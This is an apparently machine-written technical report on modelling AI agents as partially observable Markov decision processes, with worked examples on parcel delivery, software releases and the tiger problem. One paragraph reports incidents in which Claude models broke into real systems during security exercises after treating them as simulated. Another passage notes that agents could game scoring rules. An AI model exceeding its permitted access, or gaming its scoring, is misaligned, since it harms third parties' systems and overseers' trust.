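# How to model AI agents that see only part of what they act on

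## What the agent sees and what stays hidden

A decision problem is partially observable when the decision-maker cannot see all the facts that affect the result. For example, a doctor prescribing an antibiotic sees a temperature chart and a blood count but not the infection itself. Mathematicians and engineers have studied such problems since the mid-twentieth century, first for factory machines and later for robots, and researchers now apply the same mathematics to AI agents. An AI agent, in the current sense, is a program that uses a large language model (a neural network that produces text) to work on a task over many steps. It reads files, searches the web, runs code and sends messages. At each step, it chooses an action based on some pages of text that describe only a small part of the world it acts on.

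Modeling such an agent means writing down what it can see, what it cannot see, what it can do and what counts as success, precisely enough to work out how it should act and where it will probably go wrong.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the basic loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The program around the model, which Bolin calls the harness and others call the scaffold, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note about the folder the agent works in and its permissions there, and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and writes either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.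 This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead. When the user replies, the next prompt contains the whole exchange so far, including tool calls, with the reply at the end.

A single turn of this kind can include hundreds of tool calls, but Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the scaffold must send everything the model needs with every request. The model can use only the prompt and what it learned in training.

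It helps to decide early where the agent ends and its environment begins. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) counts the model and scaffold as the agent and the tools as part of the environment. Under that division, a search tool that returns ten results out of several thousand limits what the agent sees, and one can ask what a sensible agent would do with only those ten before blaming the agent's reasoning.

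### State, observation, history, belief and policy

Suppose a user writes to an agent on Thursday morning: "My parcel was due yesterday. Please get it to me before the weekend." The agent can open the courier's tracking page, message the depot, ask the user a question or book a new delivery slot.

The *hidden state* consists of the facts that affect the result but that the agent cannot observe directly, whether they concern the world, the user or other agents. Here it includes the parcel's location, which could be the van, the depot or a neighbour's hallway. Less obviously, it includes the fact that the user leaves town at noon on Friday, so a delivery that afternoon would be useless. *State* on its own means all the facts that affect the result, including the visible ones.

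An *observation* is what the agent receives at one step, such as a tracking page that shows "out for delivery", last updated at 7:40. The user's opening message is also an observation. *ComplexMCP* (2026), which tests agents on large sets of connected tools, likewise counts both user input and tool output as observations. The *history* is the full sequence of actions and observations so far: the user's request, opening the page, the page's text, the message to the depot, and the depot's reply.

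A *belief* is a probability distribution over hidden states, given the history. Leaving the travel plans aside, the agent's belief after it has read the tracking page might be 0.70 for the van, 0.25 for the depot and 0.05 for the neighbour. Keeping only the best guess, the van, would discard the one-in-four chance that makes a message to the depot worth sending. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) makes the same point with a robot lost in an office building. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it simply picked the likelier floor, it would have no reason to stop and read the sign on the wall to find out which floor it is on.

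A belief in this sense is a list of numbers that an analyst can compute. The definition does not require the language model to hold that list internally.

Last, a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action, or the probability of each action, from the information the agent has. Part of one might be "If the tracking page is more than three hours old, message the depot; otherwise wait an hour and look again." A language model agent's policy is whatever the model and the scaffold together do with a given prompt, and nobody writes it out in this way. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* therefore splits it into the model's choices of text and the scaffold's choices about prompting, memory and the routing of tool calls. Changing either one changes the policy.

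### From chess to cards

Chess players see the whole position, so a player who takes over at move thirty can usually choose as well as one who has watched from the start. There are small exceptions. For example, castling depends on whether the king has already moved, which the board alone does not show. In many card games, some cards are hidden in the deck or face down in the discard pile, so a player who remembers the cards already seen has an advantage over one who looks only at the table. Opponents with cards of their own add a further difficulty, which requires game theory.

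The standard model for the chess-like case, with the opponent's choices treated as part of the environment, is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Kaelbling and colleagues define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for rewards. The agent always knows the current state. The next state may be a matter of chance, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. This is the Markov property, and because of it an MDP agent can choose its actions from the current state alone, without any memory of earlier ones.

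The *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, keeps all of this but hides the state from the agent. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) illustrates the difference by extending Howard's earlier description of an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads. Monahan covers the pond in fog, so the frog no longer knows for certain which pad it is on, though it can gather some information before it jumps.

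A POMDP is a tuple, or ordered list, ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ⟩. The numbers in the right-hand column are made up for the parcel example.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the parcel case |
|---|---|---|
| S | The set of possible states | Every combination of where the parcel is and when the user leaves |
| A | The set of actions | Open the tracking page, message the depot, ask the user, book a slot, close the task |
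| T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | If the parcel is at the depot, booking a slot puts it on Friday's van with probability 0.9 |
| R(s, a) | The expected immediate reward for action a in state s | +10 for closing the task once the parcel has arrived in time, −1 for each question to the user |
| Ω | The set of possible observations | Every text that the page, the depot or the user might send back |
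| O(s′, a, o) | The probability of observation o, after action a has led to state s′ | The page shows "out for delivery" with probability 0.95 if the parcel is in the van, and 0.30 if it is at the depot and the driver forgot to scan it in |
| γ | The discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less | At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value |

The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. One can also read γ as the probability that the task continues after each step, so a low value describes an agent that may have to stop at any moment. Kaelbling and colleagues list only the first six parts of the tuple and introduce γ when they state the agent's aim. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the settings in which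 developers train and test agents, includes γ in the tuple. This difference does not change the model. The MDP is the special case in which Ω equals S and every observation is the true state.

The agent does need a different kind of policy. Rewards still depend on the state, but the agent can no longer base its choice on the state, so it has to use the history. If the office robot's policy used only the latest observation, the robot would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. The agent can summarize the history in its belief, which it computes with Bayes' rule. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a properly computed belief contains everything that past actions and observations can tell the agent about the current state.

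The model also has no separate category for actions that gather information. A message to the depot brings back a reply and may also prompt a clerk to put the parcel on the next van. O describes the reply, and T describes the parcel's move to the van.

Monahan points out that in a POMDP the decision maker knows every part of the tuple, including all the probabilities, and lacks only the current state. That is a fair assumption for a machine with four possible faults and a long maintenance log, but a poor one for an agent on the open web, because Li and colleagues class the web's changes from one step to the next as intractable to model. For language model agents, the POMDP is therefore mostly a way to state the problem and notice which parts have been left out, and much less often a problem to solve outright by computer.

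### Where the model came from

Monahan credits Dynkin and Sirjaev with the first studies of how to control a random process under incomplete information, and Drake with the first explicit POMDP. Later writers tend to cite Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), which came out of control theory, as the founding paper. In the 1970s the subject belonged to operations research, the mathematics of running factories and supply lines. Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) used machine maintenance as its example. The controller cannot see the machine's inner condition, only outputs that are probabilistically related to it. By 1982 Monahan had added quality control and internal auditing to the list of uses. The subject moved into AI in the 1990s with Cassandra, Kaelbling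 and Littman's *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994), followed by the longer 1998 paper with the robot in the office building.

Researchers on language model agents later adopted the model from that work. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) cites the 1998 paper for its definition. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) adds a set of instructions to the tuple because a language agent gets its goal in words. Both papers define T as a function that returns a single next state. This removes the uncertain effects of actions, which the older authors cared about, but the state is still hidden.

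The word "state" has more than one meaning in this literature. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* uses it for the task prompt plus the conversation history, and *Represented but Not Used* (2026) uses "decision state" for the current observation plus the history before it. Both consist of things the agent has in front of it. This report follows the older usage, in which the state is the underlying situation behind what the agent sees.

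### Five things a language model agent commonly cannot see

A tool output may show an agent only part of its environment. WebArena is a set of working websites on which researchers test web agents. According to Li and colleagues, the agent sees only the browser tab in focus, or the part of a page that fits in the window, and has to infer the rest of the site from its history. For example, an order form that looks complete may have a required field below the visible part of the page.

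*What the user wants.* In Bolin's walkthrough of Codex, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The agent adds one and reports that it has finished. The user replies that the diagram is not bad but is missing the bike shed, a programmers' joke about trivial details. The agent's observation was the original request, which didn't mention a bike shed. The user's wish for one was part of the hidden state, and the agent learned of it only after declaring the work done.

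An agent's own earlier steps can become hidden from it. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hundreds of tool calls can fill it. When the record of the conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter one, a process called compaction. Suppose a test failed at step 12 and the shorter record omits the failure. The agent saw the failure at the time, and it is still part of the full history, but at step 200 the agent has no more access to it than to a file it never opened. In the classical model, by contrast, whatever the agent has observed stays available to it, directly or through its belief.

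*What other agents know.* In the game-playing system of *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, several subagents can share the work, each with its own prompt. A table of zeros and ones determines which subagents send messages to which others. If the entry from subagent 2 to subagent 5 is zero, subagent 5 can learn what subagent 2 has found only through another subagent, if at all. Subagent 5 may then choose a move on the assumption that nobody has explored the next room, even though subagent 2's prompt contains a description of that room.

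An agent may not know whether its setting is real or a test. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected to the open internet. In July the company had attributed the first three incidents to the models' belief that their targets were part of the exercise. It has since withdrawn that explanation as too strong, because there was considerable evidence that the network was real and, in its view, the models' reasoning had leaned towards treating it as a simulation anyway.

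## Writing down the hidden state, the observations and the goal

On Tuesday, a user writes to an agent: "Version 4.2 is ready. Can you get it out?" The company runs two servers, blue and green. One serves customers while the other is a spare, and they swap roles every few weeks. The agent does not know whether the build (the packaged program it would install) is sound or faulty, which server is serving customers, or whether the user wants the update out today or only after Thursday's announcement. Each question has two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hidden states.

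Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the build is sound with probability 0.8, blue is live with probability 0.7, and the user wants the update today with probability 0.6. If the three facts are independent, the state "sound, blue, today" has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, and "faulty, green, later" has probability 0.024. Independence is an assumption that may fail. For example, a user in a hurry may have skipped a review, which would make faults more likely in the states where the user wants the update today. The seven-part tuple doesn't include these starting probabilities, but the agent needs them, and the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists them as part of the model.

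### The release task in full

The agent can run the tests, read a server status page, ask the user, release to blue, release to green, or hold the release and report back. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) separates actions that mainly change what the agent knows from actions that commit it to a result. The first three actions here only gather information, and each carries a 1-point penalty.

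| Action | Possible observations | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Pass, fail | Pass with 0.90 if the build is sound, 0.18 if it is faulty |
| Read the status page | "Blue live", "green live" | The page names the right server with 0.95 |
| Ask the user | "Today", "later", no reply | A true answer with 0.80, no reply with 0.20 |

A faulty build passes the tests with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Four faults in five always make the tests fail. The tests don't cover the fifth, so a build with that kind of fault passes as often as a sound one, with probability 0.9. The entry for "no reply" is more doubtful because it has the same probability whatever the user wants, which means the agent learns nothing from silence. Someone who needs the update out today is probably watching for messages, so silence should be some evidence for "later".

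| Final action | Sound build | Faulty build |
|---|---|---|
| Release to the live server, user wants it today | +10 | −40 |
| Release to the live server, user wants it later | −5 | −40 |
| Release to the spare server | −6 | −6 |
| Hold, user wants it today | −4 | −4 |
| Hold, user wants it later | 0 | 0 |

Gathering information does not change the hidden state, and a release or a hold ends the episode. If the agent has done neither after ten actions, the task counts as a hold. With so few steps, later rewards don't need to be discounted, so γ = 1.

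It helps to check such a table before using it. If the agent acts at once, the expected value is −2.4 for holding and −5.16 for releasing to blue. An agent that knew the state for free would average +4.32, so it can be worth using a few points to find out the state. If the penalty for a faulty release were 5 instead of 40, releasing to blue without checking would have an expected value of −0.26, which is better than holding. Small errors in the table can also change the best action. If the entry for the spare server were −3 instead of −6, an agent with a faulty build and an impatient user would do best to install the build there, where no customer could reach it, because the penalty would be smaller than for admitting a delay.

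### What goes into the state, and how finely

A fact belongs in the state if it changes a payoff or the probability of something the agent may observe later. The build's file size does neither. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning*, train agents against a simulated user whose persona may be expert, beginner or novice. The persona affects the user's messages, which the agent observes, so it belongs in the state even when it doesn't change the goal.

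The same test shows how finely to divide a fact. The eight-state model has a single value, "faulty", for both faults the tests catch and faults they miss. This works if the agent runs the tests only once, when a pass leaves a 1 in 21 chance of a fault. But if the tests pass three times, the eight-state model gives a chance of 1 in 501, because it counts each pass as independent evidence. The correct figure is still 1 in 21, since the first pass already ruled out the faults the tests can catch. Splitting "faulty" into two values gives 12 states and the right answer, even though the two kinds of fault have identical payoffs.

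Here the hidden state includes the user's wish, along with the build and the servers. *CoVe* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does the same for customer-service agents, and its transition function lets the wish change over time. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents whose tools keep changing, treats the user's intent as a separate hidden variable that stays fixed throughout the task. *Asking Before Acting* (2023) uses a related model, the contextual MDP, in which a context that the agent often does not know varies from one environment to the next. Separating out a fixed variable doesn't change the arithmetic, since it can always be moved into the state as a part that never changes. But assuming that intent is fixed matters when people change their minds. If a customer complains at three o'clock and the user then asks for the release today, a model with a fixed intent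 treats that request as evidence about what the user wanted all along.

### When the reward arrives and when the episode ends

Recent work on language model agents mostly rewards the agent at the end of the task. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) assumes only a yes-or-no signal of completion. *ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) runs a checking program that returns 0 or 1. Tang and colleagues define a discount factor but use only the final reward.

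A yes-or-no score is easy to check, but it treats a late release the same as an outage. Suppose the agent knows which server is live and that the user wants the update today. With the payoffs in the table, releasing is better than holding only if the probability that the build is sound is above 0.72. With a yes-or-no score that gives 1 for releasing a sound build or holding a faulty one, and 0 otherwise, the threshold would fall to 0.5.

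The exact scoring rule also matters. Qiao and colleagues count a task as a success if the agent's changes to the database include all the required ones, so an agent unsure which server is live could release to both and pass. Chen and colleagues guard against this by penalizing operations that match no requirement. In *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, where agents search large bodies of text, Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026) subtract a penalty for each action from the score for the final answer.

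The agent in the release task ends the episode itself. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues generate, the simulated user ends the episode once satisfied. In both cases, some consequences arrive after the end. A fault may take three days to surface, so the −40 has to cover all the expected damage, including any that appears on Friday. Scoring only what happened by six o'clock on Tuesday would record many faulty releases as successes.

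### What the POMDP adds beyond notation

Chen and colleagues call their model a simplified POMDP. It has no reward and no observation probabilities, and they never compute a belief from it. They start with exact requirements drawn from a database, such as canceling a particular order, and replace the identifiers with vaguer descriptions. An order number, for example, becomes a description of the clothes in the order. A simulated user gradually reveals the vague version, and a rule-based checker then compares the agent's tool calls with the exact requirements. The POMDP tuple marks what the user knows and the agent does not, but the method would work the same without it. The researchers also made sure that each vague description fits only one item, a precaution real users don't take.

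The notation helps Qiao and colleagues design their experiment by separating the user's hidden intent from the version of the tools, which stays fixed within an episode and changes between episodes. Each of their 1,588 tasks keeps the same intent and target across six versions, so a drop in success from one version to the next points to the tools. The best system they tested, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, now an older model, completed 42.3% of tasks.

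*ProgAgent* splits the state into the environment (databases, files and tools) and the interaction history, which the agent can see. Ordinary tool calls add every result to that history. Alternatively, the model can write a program that calls the tools, keeps the results in variables and prints only what it needs. Li and colleagues roughly doubled the size of the environment three times without changing the instructions or tools. The chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task at least once in eight tries fell from 0.95 to 0.42 with ordinary calls but stayed above 0.90 with programs. The result for programs is probably too high, because the researchers had kept only tasks that this model solved at least once in eight tries with programs. Still, the split let them vary how much is hidden separately from how much of the tools' output reaches the prompt.

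Kausik and colleagues make the most use of the POMDP model. Their hidden state is the whole body of text being searched, and a given search always returns the same passages, so observations are incomplete but never noisy. A good POMDP agent keeps a belief about the hidden state and stops when another search is unlikely to be worth the effort. Common scaffolds leave both to the language model, so they added a short running record of facts and open questions, and a rule that ends the search when queries repeat and return few new passages. With the record written as free text, accuracy rose in ten of twelve combinations of scaffold and task. The stopping rule reduced token use by up to 39%. They tested only one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and neither addition calculates a probability over hidden states.

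That last point holds widely. *SeekerGym* (2026) uses a structured text record because an explicit belief over which passages the agent has found is intractable. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a language model updates its notes and a probability estimate at each step, in a loop built to resemble a POMDP. The researchers say they are "not actually doing Bayesian inference in any technical sense".

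### Matching the model to the situation

When several agents share one reward, the model is a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement* (2019) defines a solution as one policy per agent, each depending only on that agent's own past actions and observations.

| Situation | Model | What an agent can base its choice on | In the release task |
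|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, everything visible | MDP | The current state | A dashboard shows the build's condition, the live server and the wanted date |
| One agent, hidden state | POMDP | Its history, or the belief computed from it | The task as set out above |
| One agent that forgets | POMDP with limited memory, or a decision problem with imperfect recall | Whatever record survives | Compaction drops a failed test run |
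| Several agents, one goal | Dec-POMDP | Its own history | One agent runs the tests and another controls the servers |
| Several agents, different goals | Partially observable stochastic game | Its own history and what it expects the others to do | A contractor's agent earns a fee for every release |

### When the true state is not on the list

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes an agent working across a company's files and services. The hidden state may include millions of documents, along with service settings and system logs, and is generally too large to write into a prompt.

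The size of the state space may be a lesser problem than not having one. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) argue in *State-Centric Decision Process* that web pages and terminals produce text but supply no state space. The distinctions that matter also depend on the goal. An agent paying at a shop's online checkout must tell apart two situations that an agent summarizing the site can treat as the same. The equations for updating a belief require a fixed set of states and transitions, which is missing here. This is a strong objection to using one state space for every purpose, but a weaker one to a model built for a single task, where the modeler knows the goal, or at least the two or three goals the user might have.

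Their own remedy is to have the agent build its states as it goes. Before acting, it writes a checkable statement of how things should look afterwards, and the statement becomes a state only if the next observation confirms it. On a travel-planning test, the method satisfied 97.4% of hard constraints such as the budget, 14.8 percentage points more than the rival system ATLAS. But the proof that these states have the Markov property assumes that the environment's response depends on the past only through the last confirmed statement and the rest of the plan. An unseen swap of the two servers would break that assumption.

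A list of states that omits the true one can also mislead the agent without any sign of trouble. Suppose the company is partway through a migration, and both servers are live. The status page names whichever one answered last. The agent reads it six times and gets blue, green, blue, green, blue, green. None of the eight states allows for two live servers, so in the model the contradictory readings can only be page errors, and the agent's belief that only blue is live swings between 0.98 and 0.70. If the agent stops after a "blue", it releases the update with 98% confidence, and half the customers never get it.

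The eight-state model gives that run of readings a probability of about 1 in 9,300, which anyone who checks can take as a warning that the model may be missing a state. A common precaution is to add a ninth state, "something else", in which every reading is equally likely. If this state starts at a probability of 0.01, the six readings raise it to about 0.60. Someone still has to decide what the agent should do in that state, and the obvious choice is to hold the release and tell a person.

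### Doing without a handwritten state

One alternative is to drop the state and let the policy work from the raw history. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) shows that such a policy can still represent the best policy for a POMDP with a limited number of steps. But the number of possible histories can be very large. The release task has seven possible pairs of information-gathering action and observation, so after nine such steps there are 7⁹, or about 40 million, possible histories, whereas a belief has only eight probabilities. Language model agents still mostly work this way, and rely on training to treat similar histories alike. Jeong and colleagues point out that without a state, there is nothing on which to define progress.

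Another alternative describes the situation entirely through forecasts of what the agent would see. Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed these *predictive state representations* in 2001. The agent stores "if I ran the tests now, they would pass with probability 0.756" instead of "the build is sound with probability 0.8". The two carry the same information, because 0.18 + 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.756. For a POMDP with n states, forecasts about at most n well-chosen sequences of actions and observations are enough to predict everything else. Forecasts are appealing because the agent can check each one against what happens, whereas it may never learn whether a build was sound. But the description omits any fact that affects only the payoff and never shows up in an observation, unless rewards count as observations too.

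A third approach is to have a language model write the POMDP. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called Pinductor, tested on small puzzle worlds such as a grid crossed by a wall of lava, where the agent sees only a 3 × 3 patch. The language model gets a description of the task, ten recorded episodes and a schema listing the fields of the state, such as the agent's position and the object it carries. It then writes short programs for the starting state, transitions, observations and rewards. Pinductor never sees the true hidden states, so it simulates a handful of possible ones under those programs and weights them by how well their predicted observations match the recordings. It sends the worst mismatches back to the language model, which revises the programs.

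After at most three further episodes of practice, agents planning with these programs won 83% of the time in the lava world and 80% in a maze of four rooms. POMDP Coder, an earlier method that, unlike Pinductor, sees the hidden states during learning, won 90% and 60%. DreamerV3, a standard learning method without a language model, started from the same recordings and won 39% and 91% after a thousand episodes. Programs that relied on prior knowledge alone, written from a single request without repair or practice, won only 8% and 5%. Pinductor does not solve the open-ended part of the problem, because people wrote the schema and the method learns how the listed variables behave without looking for others.

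### How a gap in the model shows in behavior

Kausik and colleagues observe that search agents usually cannot tell whether something is missing from the text or they just haven't found it, because they don't track how much of the text they have covered. In one of their records, an agent was asked who performed at a birthday concert. It ran one search, got five passages and declared the question unanswerable, though the question had an answer.

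A wrong rule can instead keep an agent moving without solving its task. In one of Pinductor's worlds, a gripper stacks blocks in three columns and sees only the column it is over. None of the 780 recorded steps pushed it against the end of the row, so the recordings fit both a world where the gripper stops there and one where it reappears at the other end. Some of the programs wrongly had it reappear. Agents using them never solved the puzzle, and 38% of their moves changed nothing, compared with 6% for agents using correct programs. Practice did not reliably correct the error. In two of ten runs the wrong rule lasted through all three episodes, and in three others it appeared along the way.

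Some programs for the lava world were also wrong, but they did little damage. In half of the runs, the final program made lava impossible to enter, when entering it actually ends the episode. Those runs scored 0.457 on average, against 0.514 for the rest. The best plan goes around the lava under either rule. Six and colleagues conclude that an error does no harm if the action it overrates still ranks below the best one, but makes the agent fail if it makes a bad action look best.

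In the release task, the payoffs can determine whether a modelling error changes the agent's decision. After one pass, the build is sound with probability 0.952, but the eight-state model wrongly raises this probability with every rerun. If the payoff for a faulty release is −40, the agent needs a probability of only 0.72 to release, so the error doesn't affect its decision. If the payoff is −400, it needs 0.966. An agent using the eight-state model would then rerun the tests, reach 0.990 and release a build that still has a 1 in 21 chance of being faulty.

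## Updating beliefs and deciding when to act

An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open a door or listen for the tiger. Listening loses 1 point and produces a report of "left" or "right", which matches the tiger's side with probability 0.85. Opening the door to the reward gains 10 points, and opening the door to the tiger loses 100.

This is the tiger problem, usually credited to Cassandra and colleagues. It has only two hidden states, so it is small enough to solve by hand, and researchers now also use it to test language models. The agent updates its belief the same way as in the release task, where one passed test raised the probability of a sound build from 0.8 to 0.952.

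### Predict, then correct

The agent updates its belief in two steps, which together make up a *Bayes filter*. It first predicts how its action may have changed the state, and then corrects that prediction in light of the observation. If b(s) is the current probability of state s, and T and O are the transition and observation probabilities of the POMDP, the two steps are:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

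b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Σₓ O(x, a, o) b̄(x)

The first line adds up the probabilities of all the ways of arriving in state s′. The second multiplies the result by the probability of getting observation o in that state, then divides by the total over all states x so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side. If it hears "left", the correction gives 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for right, and dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.85 for left. A second "left" raises this to 0.970, and a third to 0.9945. If the third report is "right" instead, the belief falls from 0.970 back to 0.85, the same as after a single "left".

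Each "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 17/3, and each "right" divides them by the same number, so only the difference between the two counts matters. An agent that has heard "left" twelve times and "right" ten times should have the same belief as one that has heard "left" twice and nothing else. This holds only if the reports are independent, which the repeated test runs in the release task were not.

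The prediction step matters more when the agent's actions change the state. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a robot in a ring-shaped corridor with 26 positions and three identical doors. Its sensor distinguishes doors from bare wall with 90% accuracy, and each move takes it three, four or five positions forward. After the first move the sensor reports a door, so the belief peaks at each of the three doors. After the second move it reports a door again, and because of the doors' spacing, one position now fits both readings much better than the others. After the third move it reports bare wall. Most of the corridor is bare wall, so this reading does little to narrow the belief, which the uncertain length of the move has spread out again.

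### How many reports are enough

If the agent thinks a door is safe with probability p, opening it has an expected payoff of 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100, which is zero at p = 0.909. One report gives p = 0.85, which is too low to justify opening the door. A second agreeing report raises p above 0.909.

Even after the agent passes break-even for opening a door, it may do better to listen again, since another report may be worth more than the penalty for listening. The table compares four rules for a single round without discounting. Under each rule, the agent listens until one side leads by a set number of reports, then opens the other door.

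| Lead required | Probability the door is safe | Expected payoff of opening | Average number of reports | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.9990 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

Each report moves the lead towards the tiger's true side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average. An agent that stops at a lead of two is right with probability 0.970 and wrong with probability 0.030, so its average final lead towards the true side is 2 × (0.970 − 0.030) = 1.88. It therefore needs 1.88 / 0.7, or about 2.7, reports on average. Raising the required lead from three to four adds half a point to the expected payoff of opening but requires about one and a half more reports.

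Kaelbling and colleagues study a version in which the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues, with later rewards discounted. In this version it is best to open a door once one side has a lead of two, because extra listening delays the next round as well as losing a point. Even without discounting, and counting the opening as a step, waiting for a lead of two earns about 1.1 points per step, and waiting for a lead of three earns about 1.0. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the best lead rose to five.

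The best action also depends on how many steps are left. With one step left, the agent should open a door if its belief is above 0.90, slightly below break-even, because the only alternative is to lose 1 point listening for a report it can't use. With two steps left in the repeated game, listening first is always at least as good as opening a door, however sure the agent is. If it opened a door first, the tiger would move, and the agent would have one step left and no idea where the tiger was.

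### Planning over beliefs

Comparing four rules was enough here because the sensible rules were easy to list. The general method treats the belief itself as the state. The agent always knows its own belief, so the POMDP becomes an MDP over beliefs, and the value of each belief satisfies a *Bellman equation*:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

V(b) is the most reward the agent can expect from belief b onwards. The first sum is the expected immediate reward for action a. The second averages the values of the agent's possible next beliefs, weighted by how likely each observation is. The Bayes filter produces each next belief b′ from b, a and o.

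In the single-round tiger problem, the equation compares opening a door now with listening and then acting as well as possible:

| Lead so far | Belief | Open now | Listen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45.0 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

At a lead of two, the next report matches the earlier ones with probability 0.829. If it does, the agent opens the door, for an expected reward of 9.4; otherwise the lead drops back to one, which is worth 6.2. Weighting these values by their probabilities and subtracting the penalty for listening gives about 7.8 for listening again, more than the 6.7 for opening the door now.

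A planner can keep only the belief and discard the rest of the history because, by the Markov property, the past can affect the future only through the current state. If two histories lead to the same belief, every plan has the same expected value after either of them. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes a program that computes the belief outside a language model and passes it to the model. The paper also proves a converse. If some other summary of the history can be updated one step at a time and is enough to predict the state and the next observation, then one can always recover the belief from it.

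The agent may not need to calculate probabilities while it acts. Kaelbling and colleagues turned their solution to the repeated tiger problem into a small graph, in which each node specifies an action and each report determines the next node. In effect, the graph tracks which side has had more reports and how many more.

### Free information cannot hurt a lone agent

A fully rational agent that remembers what it has learned cannot expect to do worse by accepting a free extra report, because it could always ignore the report and act as it would have without it.

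The same result follows from the shape of V. For any fixed plan, the expected payoff is a straight-line function of the belief. The agent picks the best plan for its belief, so V is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which makes it convex: it sags in the middle and rises towards certainty. A report moves the belief up or down, but the average of the possible new beliefs equals the old one. At 0.85, for example, the next report leads to 0.970 with probability 0.745 and to 0.5 with probability 0.255, and these average to 0.85. On a convex curve, the average of the values at two points is never below the value at the point between them, so

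Σₒ P(o) V(b′) ≥ V(b).

The two sides are equal when no report would change what the agent does. Suppose the agent has one decision left and can either open a door or give up for a reward of −1. At a lead of three, a report is worth nothing even without a penalty for listening, since the agent would open the same door whatever it heard. At a lead of two, a report is worth 0.94, because a contradictory one would stop the agent from opening a door. That is slightly less than the usual listening penalty of 1, so the agent shouldn't listen with only one decision left. In the full problem, however, listening at a lead of two is the better choice, because the agent can go on listening after a contradictory report. An agent that judges each report only by its effect on the next decision will tend to stop listening too early.

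Each condition of the theorem matters. A long tool output may cost no money but still fill the context window. An agent with a wrong model can also lose by accepting free reports, as in the repeated test runs of the release task. In a team, or when other parties react to what the agent knows, giving one agent more information can leave everyone worse off. The theorem also guarantees only the average result. About one time in 300, the first three reports are all wrong, and a careful agent opens the door to the tiger.

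### Why exact planning is hard

A plan for several steps specifies a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on. The tiger problem has three actions and two possible observations, which gives 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Most of these plans are useless. Kaelbling and colleagues found that only 5 of the 27 two-step plans are ever needed, and their algorithm avoids building most of the rest. But they reported in 1998 that it became impractical for problems with more than about 15 states and 15 observations.

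Faster computers have moved that limit, but the problem itself is hard. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) shows that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete when the state is only partly observed. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every problem in this class, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Fast methods are known for the case where the state is fully visible.

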